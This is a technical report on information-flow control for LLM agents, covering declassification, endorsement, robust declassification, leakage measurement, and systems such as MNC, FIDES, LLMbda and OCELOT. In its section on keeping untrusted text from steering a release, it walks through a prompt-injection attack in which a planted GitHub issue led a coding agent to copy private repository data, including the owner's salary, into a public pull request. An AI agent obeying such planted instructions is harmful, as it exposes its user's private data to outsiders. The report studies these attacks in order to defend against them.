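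Some designers accept only values that ordinary software can check. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) applies this restriction to text that outsiders could have written. A model may propose a value, such as a time interval, a file path or one item from a fixed list, but trusted code has to put it into a standard form, check it and tie it to one destination field. Broad explanations in natural language remain ordinary data with no authority. The paper's "declassifier" mainly performs endorsement, as this report uses the terms, but the restriction would also suit confidential data because a clear rule can be written for a time interval but usually not for an explanation.

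An operator could instead give the assistant a fixed family of answers. Suppose it must choose one of these replies to Marco:

- "Please wait for the announcement."
- "Alex will call you."
- "I'll get back to you."

None of them mentions sales, but if the assistant promises a call after a good quarter and tells Marco to wait after a bad one, he can still learn how the quarter went. The escape hatch is now the model's choice among three replies, so the model still determines what the choice reveals. The list does limit how much Marco can learn to at most log₂ 3 bits per reply, or about 1.6, and it keeps the message free of names or figures that the operator did not put there. But it does less than a narrow function to limit the subject of a disclosure.

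A third possible policy lets the assistant write anything helpful that is independent of Priya's figures. This is ordinary noninterference for the figures, and a separate model call can enforce it by leaving them out. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) instead gives a second model the protected records and the proposed output, and that model should return "SAFE" only if the output is unrelated to the records. The paper calls this check a "declassification function", but it is meant to approve only messages that need no exception, so it wouldn't help Alex tell Marco whether sales rose. Its reliability also depends on the second model's judgment about the text.

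*ArguShield* (2026) judges each value in a tool call in a similar way. It releases a value only if the value comes from an appropriate source, is warranted by the task and suits the receiving tool. It queues doubtful values for the user to confirm. This is more selective than allowing or blocking the whole call, but somebody still has to specify what the task warrants.

### Minimum-Necessary Communication

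Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, combine narrow functions with a fixed family of answers. Their protocol, Minimum-Necessary Communication, is for systems in which several agents exchange messages. In their main example, one agent knows when a user is unavailable and why, while the agent that coordinates the meeting needs only a possible time. The protocol works as follows:

1. The application issues a contract that states the purpose, recipient, permitted fields and lifetime of the disclosure. The contract also says where the recipient may forward or log it, and whether anyone may store it in memory.
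2. The application generates a finite list of candidate disclosures from the private data. They might include a full explanation, a redacted summary, a single fact and a "receipt", a short confirmation that the task is complete.
3. A validator removes every candidate that breaks the contract or does not tell the recipient enough to do its job.
4. The system selects the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk.
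5. A monitor checks the contract again whenever an agent tries to forward, log, store or retrieve the disclosure. Anything derived from it may carry tighter restrictions but not looser ones.

For the meeting, the contract names the coordinator as the recipient and permits two fields, whether a slot is possible and which slot the agent has selected. It lasts for one turn and forbids forwarding and storage. The fields define what the agent may release, the recipient and permitted destinations define where it may go, and the lifetime sets when. The fourth dimension is who, and here the application or its policy authority issues the contract, while the receiving agent cannot.

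If no candidate is acceptable, the system can ask the user, send nothing, or have a trusted broker run the private computation and return only an authorised result. An optional extension keeps a running total of the estimated risk from earlier disclosures.

#### Results

Xu and colleagues tested the protocol on 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents with private constraints must coordinate. They ran each version of the protocol on all 200 scenarios with three small open models from 2024 or earlier, for 600 runs per version. Five automated attackers tried to guess the private information, first from the final output alone and then with the agents' internal messages, tool calls, logs and memory as well. The leakage column shows the largest increase in accuracy that any attacker gained from the internal data. The last column shows how often the system allowed forbidden forwarding,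 logging, storage or later retrieval in a separate test that kept the disclosed text the same.

| Version | Tasks completed | Leakage (percentage points) | Forbidden reuse allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sharing | 37.3% | 32.6 | 97.6% |
| Rewriting the message only | 32.5% | 6.3 | 99.9% |
| MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 | 0.4% |
| MNC with risk total and broker | 37.8% | 1.7 | 0.3% |

A version that always sent a short receipt, without any contracts, also reduced leakage to 3.5 points. Most of the initial privacy gain therefore comes from limiting the message to a prepared form. The contracts add control over later use. They blocked almost all forbidden reuse while letting 99.6 per cent of the permitted deliveries through.

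The leakage figures subtract whatever an attacker can already guess from the final output. If the final output is an email to Marco that reveals the sales figures, that disclosure doesn't count as leakage. The experiment therefore measures how well the protocol protects messages between agents, and is much weaker evidence about whether the final output is acceptable.

Xu and colleagues built 400 tasks that require evidence derived from private data, including some for which no safe receipt exists. Unrestricted sharing completed 86.5 per cent of the tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4 per cent. MNC reduced exposure to 4.2 per cent, completed 68.4 per cent of the tasks and sent nothing in 22.8 per cent. Adding the risk total and the broker raised completion to 80.4 per cent and reduced exposure to 1.6 per cent, but the system passed 41.6 per cent of the cases to the broker. In those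 cases, the security of the release depends on whoever decides what the broker may return.

The protocol also completed more tasks when software assembled the messages from authorised fields than when a model wrote them freely. In a live test with 50 scenarios, it completed all 50 with software but 64 per cent with the model, because the model made formatting mistakes and copied values incorrectly. The researchers' checks found no internal leak in either version.

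"Minimum necessary" here means the least risky sufficient disclosure on the application's list, according to the application's own estimate of risk. If the list contains a full medical explanation and a redacted summary but not a simple time slot, the protocol cannot add the time slot. Xu and colleagues say they don't expect a model to find the best disclosure among all possible texts. The choice among candidates can itself depend on a secret, as with the three replies to Marco. One of the five attackers in Xu and colleagues' test could see which type of candidate the system had chosen, so the test covers some leaks of this kind but does not rule out others.

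For Alex's assistant, this means somebody has to write the candidates for Marco's question before he asks it. If the application lets a model generate them as open-ended prose from the whole mailbox, the trivial escape hatch comes back.

### A release for one exact message

An operator who cannot foresee the question can wait until the assistant has written its reply and then decide whether to release it. *Agent libOS* normally checks whether the recipient has clearance for the labels on the message. If the labels exceed that clearance but stay within a maximum set for the recipient, the system can ask a person to approve a one-time release.

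The approval covers one process, one operation, one recipient and one exact payload. The system identifies the payload by a digest, a short value calculated from the content. The approval also records the versions of the source documents, their labels, the limits of the current task and a deadline. Just before sending, the system checks that all of these still match. A successful send uses up the approval, and the agent cannot pass it to another process.

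Suppose Alex approves "Sales rose by eight per cent" for release to Marco. If the model changes "eight" to "nine" or adds a second sentence, the digest no longer matches. If Priya's email changes before the message is sent, the source version no longer matches. If the system crashes and can't determine whether the message was sent, it treats the approval as used and does not resend the message automatically. Priya's email keeps its original label throughout, so the next message based on it needs a new approval. The exception covers only confidentiality, so approving the release doesn't make untrusted data acceptable for an operation that requires trusted data.

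The one-time release is much narrower than naming the model's output function as an escape hatch. The function covers every reply the model could write, while the one-time release covers a single reply and forbids all others until someone approves them. Specifying the exact payload also makes the exception easy to enforce, but it does not state in advance which replies deserve approval. Alex decides that, and the decision may depend on the same secrets the model read. Marco receives a message when the model writes it and Alex accepts it. To describe what Marco can learn across all possible mailboxes, the operator would therefore have to name the model and Alex together as the escape hatch, and delimited release would again hold trivially.

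The published tests mainly examine enforcement. *Agent libOS* reports that all 33 tasks in its main evaluation succeeded and met the safety checks, with no unauthorised effects and no mistaken refusals in 119 checks of each kind. It also reports 42 runs with a real model, including 12 complete workflows, all of which passed. These small tests cover particular configurations and do not measure whether people approve appropriate messages. *Agent libOS* also does not claim to control what a trusted recipient does with the data after delivery. Minimum-Necessary Communication can stop another agent from forwarding a disclosure if that agent works under the same monitor, but neither system can stop Marco from repeating what he has read.

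Approvals in APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues' recovery system, work similarly. An operator could let Alex approve messages to colleagues but not to outside addresses, and a compromised model could not extend that authority. Alex could still approve any text for Marco, unless the operator also requires a registered transformation that produces a specific output, such as a yes or a no.

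## Keeping untrusted text from steering a release

Even a narrow release rule can fail if an outsider influences how the assistant uses it. Suppose Alex lets the assistant send colleagues one document at a time from the mailbox. If the assistant reads the stranger's email before choosing a document, the stranger may control which one it sends.

### The GitHub attack

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on a coding agent. Researchers at the company, which sells security tools for agents, used a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal projects and information about the owner. Anyone may open an issue in a public repository, so the researchers opened an issue containing instructions for an agent. In the text, which Willison (2025) quotes, they complained that the project's author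 deserved more recognition and asked for someone to read the README files in all the author's repositories.

The researchers then, acting as the owner, asked Claude 4 Opus, which had access to the account through GitHub's MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change) in the public one. The pull request revealed the name of a private project and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. In Microsoft's version of the attack, the issue contains an instruction to post the private data as a public comment.

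Invariant Labs does not consider this a flaw in the server's code. The agent only made calls that the owner's account permitted. Claude Desktop, the app in the demonstration, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The attacker could tell the agent which secrets to fetch and where to put them because the agent had both the public issue and the private repositories in its context. If it had read only the private repositories, it might still have published something private by mistake, but no outsider could have chosen what. An attacker could have made it write nonsense if it had read only the public issue, but could not have obtained any secrets. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out.

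Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. This stops the attack, but it also stops the agent from copying a fix between two public repositories, which would reveal nothing private. Microsoft's narrower rule forbids public posts only when the context is both untrusted and private, but this still blocks posts the owner has asked for. To allow some of these posts, an operator has to decide how much influence an outsider may have over a release.

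### Active and passive attackers

Zdancewic and Myers defined robust declassification in 2001. As summarised in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026), a system has this property if every active attacker learns no more than a passive version of the same attacker, who watches the system but does not interfere with it.

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, apply the idea to programs. In their example, `z` is secret and `y` is public:

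```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

The declassification is robust if an attacker can neither change `x`, which determines whether the program releases anything, nor get a different secret copied into `z`, which determines what it releases. For an assistant, `x` might be the decision to write to Marco, and `z` the document it attaches.

Noninterference compares two runs, but robust declassification needs four. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, explain that varying the secret shows whether the program releases anything, and varying the untrusted input shows whether the attacker can affect the release. Kanniwadi and Myers give the example of a program that publishes the product of a secret *s* and an untrusted number *u*, which starts at zero:

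| Secret | Published if the attacker leaves *u* at 0 | Published if the attacker sets *u* to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| *s* = 5 | 0 | 5 |

A passive attacker sees zero in both cases and learns nothing, but an active attacker can tell the two secrets apart, so the program isn't robust.

A simple version of the test would require that if one attack reveals the difference between two secrets, every other attack does too. This turns out to be too strict. Kanniwadi and Myers discuss this program, in which *s* is secret and the attacker controls *u₁* and *u₂*, both initially zero:

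```
if s then p := u1 else p := 1 - u2
```

If the attacker does nothing, *p* is 0 when *s* is true and 1 when it is false, so anyone who sees *p* learns *s*. If the attacker sets *u₁* to 1, then *p* is always 1 and reveals nothing. The interference has only reduced what the attacker learns. Cecchetti and colleagues call such an attack inept and add several conditions to exclude it. Kanniwadi and Myers have a simpler solution:

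```
for every active attacker A there is a passive attacker B such that
the program behaves the same with A as with B
```

Here "behaves" covers both the program's trusted outputs and whatever the attacker can leak. In the example, the passive attacker learns *s* and can work out what any active attacker would have seen, so the program passes.

A robust program can still make unacceptable releases. A program that publishes all its secrets on every run is robust, because the passive attacker already learns everything. Myers and colleagues say that robustness isn't meant to fully determine whether a release is secure. But once operators have established robustness, they can examine what the system releases when nobody interferes, without considering every possible attack.

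### Letting an outsider ask a question

Whether a release is robust depends on what the attacker can read and what they can change. Marco counts as an attacker, even if he is honest, because he reads the assistant's replies and writes some of the text in the inbox. If the assistant may tell him whether Alex is free on any day he names, his text determines which fact the assistant releases, so the release isn't robust against him.

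The login screen fails for the same reason, since any login screen has to let each guess determine which password it confirms or rules out.

Myers and colleagues therefore define a weaker property, qualified robustness, which lets untrusted data affect a release in limited ways. The programmer specifies the allowed influence by endorsing particular data, which means treating it as trusted. The login program endorses the guess. The assistant could endorse the day in Marco's question after ordinary code has checked that it is a date, and leave the rest of his email untrusted.

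The more the program endorses, the less this guarantees. If the assistant endorses Marco's entire email, any release his text causes counts as permitted. Such an endorsement would make the rule almost meaningless, as would an escape hatch that covers everything the model might write.

### The sealed-bid auction

Endorsement can also create a new vulnerability, which Cecchetti and colleagues illustrate with an auction. Alice and Bob submit secret bids to an auctioneer they both trust. The confidentiality labels allow neither of them to read either bid until both agree to its release. The auction then runs as follows:

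1. Alice submits a bid of 100. The auctioneer endorses it and sends it to both of them in a form that Bob can't read.
2. Bob submits "Alice's bid plus one". The system computes 101 without showing him either number.
3. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and releases both.

Bob wins with the lowest possible winning bid. The confidentiality labels allow this because his bid is as secret as the one it came from. The mistake is endorsing Bob's bid as if he had chosen the number himself.

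Kanniwadi and Myers call this kind of interference "mauling". The attacker changes data as a function of other data, possibly without being able to read either. They compare it to a program blanking out the first page of a file that it is allowed to write to but not read. The term comes from cryptography, where an attacker can turn a malleable ciphertext into the ciphertext of a related message without decrypting it.

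To prevent the attack, Cecchetti and colleagues require transparent endorsement, under which a program may endorse data only if the person who provided it could have read it. Bob could not have read a bid computed from Alice's, so the auctioneer may not endorse it. The bidders can fix the auction by making the confidentiality label on each bid less restrictive, so that the person who made the bid may read it. Bob then can't base his bid on Alice's, because information from her bid may not flow into something he can read.

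The login screen has a similar vulnerability if the guess carries the same secret label as the password. Faulty or malicious code can then pass in the stored password as the guess and let in someone who doesn't know it. If the guess is labeled as readable by the user, the same rule blocks this too.

Nonmalleable information flow control combines the restrictions on declassification and endorsement. Data must be trusted enough before a program may declassify it, and it must not be too secret for a program to endorse it. With only two levels of confidentiality and two of integrity, the rules for a given attacker are:

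| Data | May the program declassify it? | May the program endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and trusted | Yes | Already trusted |
| Public and untrusted | Already public | Yes |
| Secret and untrusted | No | No |

Cecchetti and colleagues prove that in their programming language, data that is both secret and untrusted always stays that way. They can guarantee full robust declassification only for programs that don't endorse any data, because endorsed data may affect later releases. The combined property holds for every program that passes their type checks.

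Kanniwadi and Myers prove that every attack on a program that passes their type checker is equivalent to one by a much weaker attacker, who can only supply values where the program endorses data and read values where it declassifies data. A reviewer therefore needs to consider an attacker's influence only at those points. Their language is small and has no model calls, but an assistant's designer might use a similar approach to limit what an operator has to inspect.

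### One model call with secret and untrusted data

Suppose a single model call reads Priya's figures and Marco's email and drafts a reply to Marco. The draft depends on figures he isn't allowed to read and on text he wrote, so it is both secret and untrusted with respect to him. The assistant can't declassify the draft, because Marco may have influenced it. It can't endorse the draft first either, because transparent endorsement requires that Marco could have read it. Under the nonmalleable rules, no sequence of declassification and endorsement makes the draft releasable.

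The stranger causes the same problem if the assistant can write to the stranger's address, or if the stranger is working with Marco. Cecchetti and colleagues define an attacker as any group of people who collude, so one member can plant the text and another can receive the answer.

Even so, the model might not leak anything. Some recent models resist all the planted instructions in a benchmark, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in the AgentDojo tests described earlier. But robustness covers every text that Marco could send. A single successful attack would disprove it, and failed attacks can't prove it, however many there are, because they try only some of those texts.

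A perfectly obedient model would fail as well. If Marco asks about the Paris office and the assistant tells him about Paris, his text has determined which secret the assistant released, even without a hidden instruction. People want an assistant to answer the questions it receives. To allow this without letting the whole email determine what is released, the operator has to extract and endorse the question before any model call combines it with the figures.

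### What a separate planner recovers

A planner that has read only Alex's request can decide on a release without influence from the inbox. If Alex says, "Tell Marco whether sales rose," the plan can use the narrow yes-or-no function described earlier. Ordinary code fetches Priya's preview by its message number and computes the answer, and the assistant declassifies that answer for Marco. A quarantined model then reads the declassified answer together with Marco's email and writes the reply.

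Marco receives the same fact whatever he or the stranger has written, so its release is robust against both. The assistant has to declassify the answer before the model reads it together with Marco's email. Otherwise, the model's output would again be both secret and untrusted.

Separation protects less when the plan leaves a choice to untrusted text. Suppose Alex says, "Send Marco the report he's asking for." The planner can fix the recipient and the tools in advance, but the assistant has to read Marco's email to find out which report he means. If he asks for the salary report, the assistant sends it to him. This is the case where an attacker gets a different secret copied into `z`. It also resembles the shop example in Sabelfeld and Sands, where an attacker chooses which card digits to release.

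Selection can also go wrong without leaking anything. If Alex tells the assistant to send Marco the growth figure from the latest message about the quarter, the stranger can send a newer message with a false figure. The assistant then sends Marco the false figure on Alex's behalf.

An operator might try to limit the attacker's influence by accepting only a choice from a short list. Choosing one of eight reports takes only three bits, but the report may be fifty pages long, so a small choice can still release a lot of information. The protection depends on what is on the list. Any choice Marco makes is acceptable if the list contains only reports that Alex is willing to send him. If it contains every document in the mailbox, Marco can pick whichever one he wants.

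### Endorsement in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues give an example of endorsement that uses a short list. An agent written in LLMbda asks a quarantined model to sort an incoming email into one of several fixed categories, then uses the category as the subject of an acknowledgement. The mail tool accepts only trusted subjects and bodies, so the program must endorse the category. The email's author can influence which category appears but cannot insert arbitrary text. Garby and colleagues also show how the system can check that the value is on the list, so the limit doesn't depend on the programmer being careful.

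LLMbda treats a label as a pair of an integrity part and a confidentiality part. Endorsement replaces the integrity part and keeps the confidentiality part:

```
value before:       (untrusted, secret)
endorse as trusted
value after:        (trusted, secret)
```

If the decision to endorse depended on restricted data, the result takes on that data's restrictions too.

The insulated theorem applies LLMbda's noninterference theorem to an observer who ignores the integrity part of every label. Endorsement changes no labels for this observer, so two runs that differ only in their secrets still look compatible, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. As in the main theorem, a secret may affect whether the program finishes. A bad endorsement can make the agent pay an attacker's bill, as it did in the banking experiment, but it cannot by itself break the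 confidentiality guarantee.

The proof still holds if the confidentiality and integrity parts of the label swap roles. The operation that weakens a label is then declassification, and the theorem guarantees that declassifying data cannot by itself make untrusted data count as trusted. This version of the theorem no longer limits which secrets the program reveals.

An assistant that both declassifies secrets and endorses outsiders' questions would need a restriction that neither version has, such as the nonmalleable rules. LLMbda can endorse a value that is both secret and untrusted, which transparent endorsement forbids. This doesn't harm confidentiality as long as the program never declassifies anything. But a program that can also declassify could endorse Bob's bid of "Alice's bid plus one" and then release the result, as the auctioneer did.

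### Microsoft's policy for posting to a channel

In June 2026, Microsoft published a sample policy for an agent that posts messages to a Teams channel. Before each post, the policy looks up the channel's members and applies these rules in order:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the post.
2. Otherwise, if every member may read the content, allow the post.
3. Otherwise, ask the user, and list the members who may not read the content.

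A final rule refuses the post, but the condition for asking is that the number of missing readers is at least zero, which is always true. The policy would therefore refuse only if it couldn't work out who was missing. For a message based on Priya's preview, it gives these results:

| Context | Who may read the content | Channel members | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Alex, Priya | Alex, Priya, Marco | Allow |
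| Untrusted | Alex, Priya | Alex, Priya | Allow |
| Untrusted | Alex, Priya | Alex, Priya, Marco | Ask, and name Marco |

Microsoft says this enforces robust declassification, because only a trusted context can declassify information without asking and a prompt injection can't trigger the release. The claim is reasonable if the labels are correct. The stranger can make the context untrusted by sending Alex an email, so the assistant has to ask about a post it would otherwise have made. This can delay or prevent a release but, much like an inept attack, doesn't give the stranger any more information. However, if the assistant asks Alex, the message may contain text influenced by an attacker, and the protection depends on whether Alex notices.

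When every member is allowed to read the content, posting it declassifies nothing, so the policy permits it even from an untrusted context. An attacker could still use this rule to post a false statement or a harmful link to Alex's colleagues.

The rule for trusted contexts has a different weakness, because it does not check who may read the content. Suppose the operator trusts Priya's email, and Alex asks the assistant to let the team know how things are going. If the assistant takes this to include the unpublished sales figures, it may post them to a channel that Marco reads. No attacker influenced the decision, so the release is robust, but Alex may not have intended it. The policy still allows the release because it accepts the model's interpretation of Alex's request as permission.

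The weakness would also affect the inbox example if an operator used the same policy for email and trusted all mail from colleagues. The context would still be trusted after the assistant read Priya's and Marco's messages, so the policy would let it send Marco the figures. Microsoft uses this leak as an example of what information-flow control should prevent. Marco's text would also have helped cause the release, but the trusted label would hide his influence.

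The operator could remove the rule for trusted contexts. The assistant would then need approval to post to anyone who isn't a permitted reader. This would give Alex a chance to catch a misunderstood request, but Alex would also have to approve the post even after writing, "Tell the team that sales rose by eight per cent." The labels can't distinguish these cases, because both messages come from a trusted context and have the same permitted readers.

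## Limiting how much a release can reveal

Robust declassification doesn't limit what a release contains. An operator who can't list the permitted facts in advance might still limit how much information a message carries, but would need a way to measure it.

### Measuring a leak by the chance of a correct guess

Researchers first measured leaks with Shannon entropy, which is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to identify a secret. Smith showed that this measure can miss a damaging leak, using an example that *Source-level reasoning* (2024) retells:

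```
if secret is divisible by 8: publish(secret)
else: publish(1)
```

Suppose a program reads a secret, random 80-bit number. It publishes the whole number one time in eight and otherwise reveals almost nothing. Shannon's measure averages the two cases and gives a leak of 10.2 bits. A program that always publishes the last 11 bits leaks slightly more by this measure, 11 bits, but it leaves an attacker only a one in 2⁶⁹ chance of guessing the whole secret, compared with about one in eight for the first program.

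In 2009, Smith proposed measuring the chance that an observer guesses the secret correctly in one try. As Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, define it, min-entropy leakage compares this chance before and after the observer sees an output:

```
V_before = max_x P(x)
V_after  = Σ_y P(y) · max_x P(x | y)

leakage  = log₂( V_after / V_before )
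```

Here *x* ranges over the possible secrets and *y* over the possible outputs. The observer always guesses the likeliest secret, and V_after is the chance that this guess is right, averaged over all outputs. By this measure, the first program leaks 77 bits and the second still leaks 11.

Suppose that, as far as Marco knows, the growth figure in Priya's email is equally likely to be any of 1,000 values, from −50.0 to 49.9 per cent. His chance of guessing it is 1 in 1,000. If the assistant tells him whether sales rose, his average chance doubles to 2 in 1,000, so the answer leaks 1 bit. Answering "Was growth exactly 8 per cent?" also leaks 1 bit. The answer is almost always no, which rules out only one value, but one time in 1,000 it gives him the exact figure.

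A yes-or-no answer can leak at most 1 bit, whatever Marco believed beforehand. For each output *y*, the product P(*y*) · max P(*x* | *y*) is the probability that one particular secret occurs together with that output. This can't exceed the probability of the most likely secret, which is V_before. V_after is the sum of these products, so with *n* possible outputs it is at most *n* times V_before, and the leakage is at most log₂ *n*.

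Marco can learn up to one more bit each time he asks. If each question halves the remaining range, ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, enough to find the growth figure exactly. Twenty answers can distinguish 1,048,576 values, which is why CaMeL's retry loop could reveal a bank balance of up to about a million. A limit of 1 bit per reply protects little unless the operator also limits the number of replies.

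### Answers with a fixed type

Costa and colleagues build capacity into the labels in FIDES. When the planner queries the quarantined model, it specifies a type for the answer. The software enforces the type by constrained decoding, which prevents the model from choosing any token that would break the required format. The answer's label then includes its type, and FIDES orders the types by how much information they can carry:

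```
bool  ⊑  enum["a", "b", "c"]  ⊑  string
```

This ordering lets a policy treat a boolean (a yes-or-no value) more leniently than a string. In the meeting-request task described earlier, the planner requests a boolean and reads it. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details in a fixed format and passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. An outsider can influence the planner's decision to create the event only through that one bit. Costa and colleagues consider a boolean unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

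The same arithmetic applies to anything the assistant might send Marco:

| What Marco may receive | Possible outcomes | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three fixed replies | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One of three fixed replies, or silence | 4 | 2 bits |
| A growth figure from the list of 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | about 1,660 bits |

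Sending no reply also counts as an outcome. The last row is 100 × log₂ 100,000 bits, enough to encode 166 growth figures. An ordinary 100-token reply will usually reveal much less, but its type doesn't guarantee that.

A type label doesn't show how much the planner can learn from several values together. In the lattice, the join of two booleans is another boolean, although together they can carry 2 bits. A planner that has read twenty booleans may have learned 20 bits, but the type part of the join is still "boolean". An operator who relies on the types must therefore also count the values the planner reads.

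The published tests of FIDES don't show how well this exception works. Costa and colleagues left out constrained decoding because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. Garby and colleagues object that the exception is hard to audit, because a reviewer can't tell whether a boolean that passed the policy on a given run was the intended release or a leak.

*L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, proposes that the software count how many bytes of each kind of restricted data an agent has read. The agent can't reveal more of that data than it has read, however much it sends. For example, an agent that has read 64 private bytes and then sends two 50-byte requests has leaked at most 64 bytes, not 100. The limit offers little protection when an assistant has read a whole mailbox, because it is then as large as the mailbox.

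For that case, *L3M* suggests that another agent work only with public data and return a list of *N* options. The agent with the private data picks one, which reveals at most log₂ *N* bits however much it has read. Alex's assistant could choose one of eight restaurants this way and reveal no more than 3 bits. But whoever writes the list influences what the choice reveals. If only one restaurant caters for a particular medical diet, choosing it may reveal an illness.

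### Adding noise to totals

When an answer summarises many people's records, the operator can limit what it reveals about each person by adding random noise. Differential privacy requires that the probabilities of the outputs hardly change when one person's record changes. For any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of outputs:

```
P(output in S | D)  ≤  e^ε · P(output in S | D′)
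```

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of 10,000 employees who each earn between 0 and 200,000. One person's salary can change the average by at most 20, so noise averaging 200 in size is enough for ε = 0.1, and the published average is still useful. With only three employees, one salary can change the average by almost 67,000, and the same protection needs noise averaging about 670,000, more than three times the highest possible salary.

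This guarantee holds whatever the observer already knows. The values of ε for successive releases add up, so an operator can cap the total and stop releasing data when it reaches the cap.

Differential privacy doesn't suit a question about one record, such as whether Alex is free on Tuesday. A useful answer has to change when Alex's calendar changes, but differential privacy allows it to change only slightly. With ε = 0.1, an assistant that is equally accurate for free and busy days can be right at most 52.5 per cent of the time, which is little better than chance.

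### A leakage budget in OCELOT

Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, apply a budget to individual records without adding noise. Their software checks everything an agent sends from the user's computer, including what it sends to a remote language model. It aims to limit how much recipients' chance of guessing the user's secrets can rise over a whole task. Experts first write a rubric for each kind of task, which lists the secret fields, the recipients that need them, the cost of revealing them and the total budget. Each outgoing message then goes through these steps:

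1. A local language model, the defender, marks the parts of the message that may reveal a secret. It labels each with the field involved and whether the recipient needs it.
2. The defender proposes what to do with each part: keep it, replace it with a coarser value, replace it with a fixed template, black it out or delete it.
3. Ordinary software, the verifier, makes the changes and checks the labels against the rubric. It treats sensitive fields that the defender failed to label as having the highest risk.
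4. The verifier looks up the cost of each change. If a part might reveal any of several fields, it uses the highest cost. It adds these costs and multiplies the total by 1, 2 or 4, depending on how far the operator trusts the recipient.
5. If the budget covers the cost, the verifier records it in a signed ledger and sends the message. Otherwise it tries a less revealing version, and if none works, it refuses or asks the user.

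The defender can't authorise a message or set its cost. The list of changes also leaves out paraphrasing, because a paraphrase that preserves the useful meaning also preserves the leak.

In Xie and Li's example, an agent buys a flight. The airline needs the passenger's name and date of birth, to which Xie and Li assign placeholder values of 1.2 and 1.4 bits. The airline is a required service, so its multiplier is 1 and the message uses 2.6 bits of a 4-bit budget. If the agent sent the same details to a less trusted recipient with a multiplier of 2, they would count as 5.2 bits. That exceeds the budget, so the verifier would not send them unchanged.

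#### The guarantee and the measurements

The proof that charges stay within the budget is a short induction. The total starts at zero, and the verifier adds a new cost only if the new total is no more than *B*:

```
cost₁ + cost₂ + … + cost_k  ≤  B
```

This guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls the defender, but it covers only the numbers in the ledger. It would hold just as well if the rubric set all of those numbers to zero.

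Xie and Li tested empirically whether the charges cover what a recipient can infer. They set the charges by having two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 27B, guess secrets from the altered messages, then measured leakage with two stronger models. The charge was high enough for 96.6 per cent of releases against the original models but only 92.1 per cent against the stronger ones. The shortfalls averaged only 0.06 bits, and most came from text that the system had kept or made coarser. A safety margin and a second check raised coverage against the stronger models to 95.3 per cent, though a still stronger model might infer more.

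The defender's labels are another weak point. A wrong label got past the verifier in 1.7 per cent of attacks designed to hide or mislabel a secret.

Xie and Li compared OCELOT with CaMeL, RTBAS and three systems that judge or measure each release separately: FlexGuard, PrivacyChecker and AgentDAM. They used AgentDojo, their own set of 500 synthetic tasks, and three privacy benchmarks, for a total of 22,585 runs. They also tested a version of OCELOT with fixed rules in place of the defender, and a version of AgentDAM with a budget. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the five benchmarks, and the last column shows how often a system exceeded a common limit of 4 bits:

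| System | Leakage (bits) | Tasks completed | Runs over 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.27–0.49 | 89–93% | 0% |
| OCELOT with fixed rules | 0.66–1.63 | 72–86% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0.43–0.83 | 49–67% | 0% |
| RTBAS | 0.89–2.31 | 70–84% | 16.4% |
| AgentDAM with a budget | 0.88–2.34 | 68–84% | 7.2% |
| PrivacyChecker | 0.72–4.83 | 73–89% | 37.9% |
| FlexGuard | 0.81–5.21 | 75–90% | 41.3% |
| AgentDAM | 1.94–6.14 | 79–92% | 52.6% |

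OCELOT leaked the least and completed the most tasks on every benchmark. Even with fixed rules, it did better than AgentDAM with a budget, which suggests that the option of sending a coarser value matters, in addition to the budget. CaMeL's leakage was closest to OCELOT's, but CaMeL can only send a field in full or refuse, so it completed far fewer tasks.

The leakage figures exclude everything an agent sends to a required service, such as the airline, so they don't measure whether those releases were acceptable. Two of the baselines are also odd choices. FlexGuard is, according to its title, a tool for content moderation, and AgentDAM is the benchmark for leaks by web agents that Štorek and colleagues used to test GIF.

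The zero in the last column also doesn't follow from the proof. When Xie and Li removed the rule that treats unlabelled text as high-risk, 14.3 per cent of runs exceeded the limit, although the proof about the ledger doesn't depend on that rule.

OCELOT did slightly worse on 200 tasks that people had written and labelled independently of the rubrics. Leakage was 0.61 bits and the agent completed 85.4 per cent of the tasks, which was still better than the other systems. The checks added about 18 per cent to the running time.

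### Why bits do not measure harm

Suppose 1 per cent of employees have a certain illness, and the assistant tells Marco whether a particular colleague has it. Before he hears, his best guess is that she is healthy, which has a 99 per cent chance of being right. Afterwards he is certain. The leakage is

```
log₂(1 / 0.99)  ≈  0.015 bits
```

A 4-bit budget would allow 275 such disclosures at a multiplier of 1. Telling Marco which of two equally likely restaurants she prefers would use 1 bit, almost 70 times as much as disclosing her diagnosis.

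The calculation is correct. Marco could already guess most people's health by assuming everyone is well, so learning the truth hardly improves his average success. But when someone is ill, his belief that she has the illness rises from 1 per cent to certainty, a change the average barely reflects.

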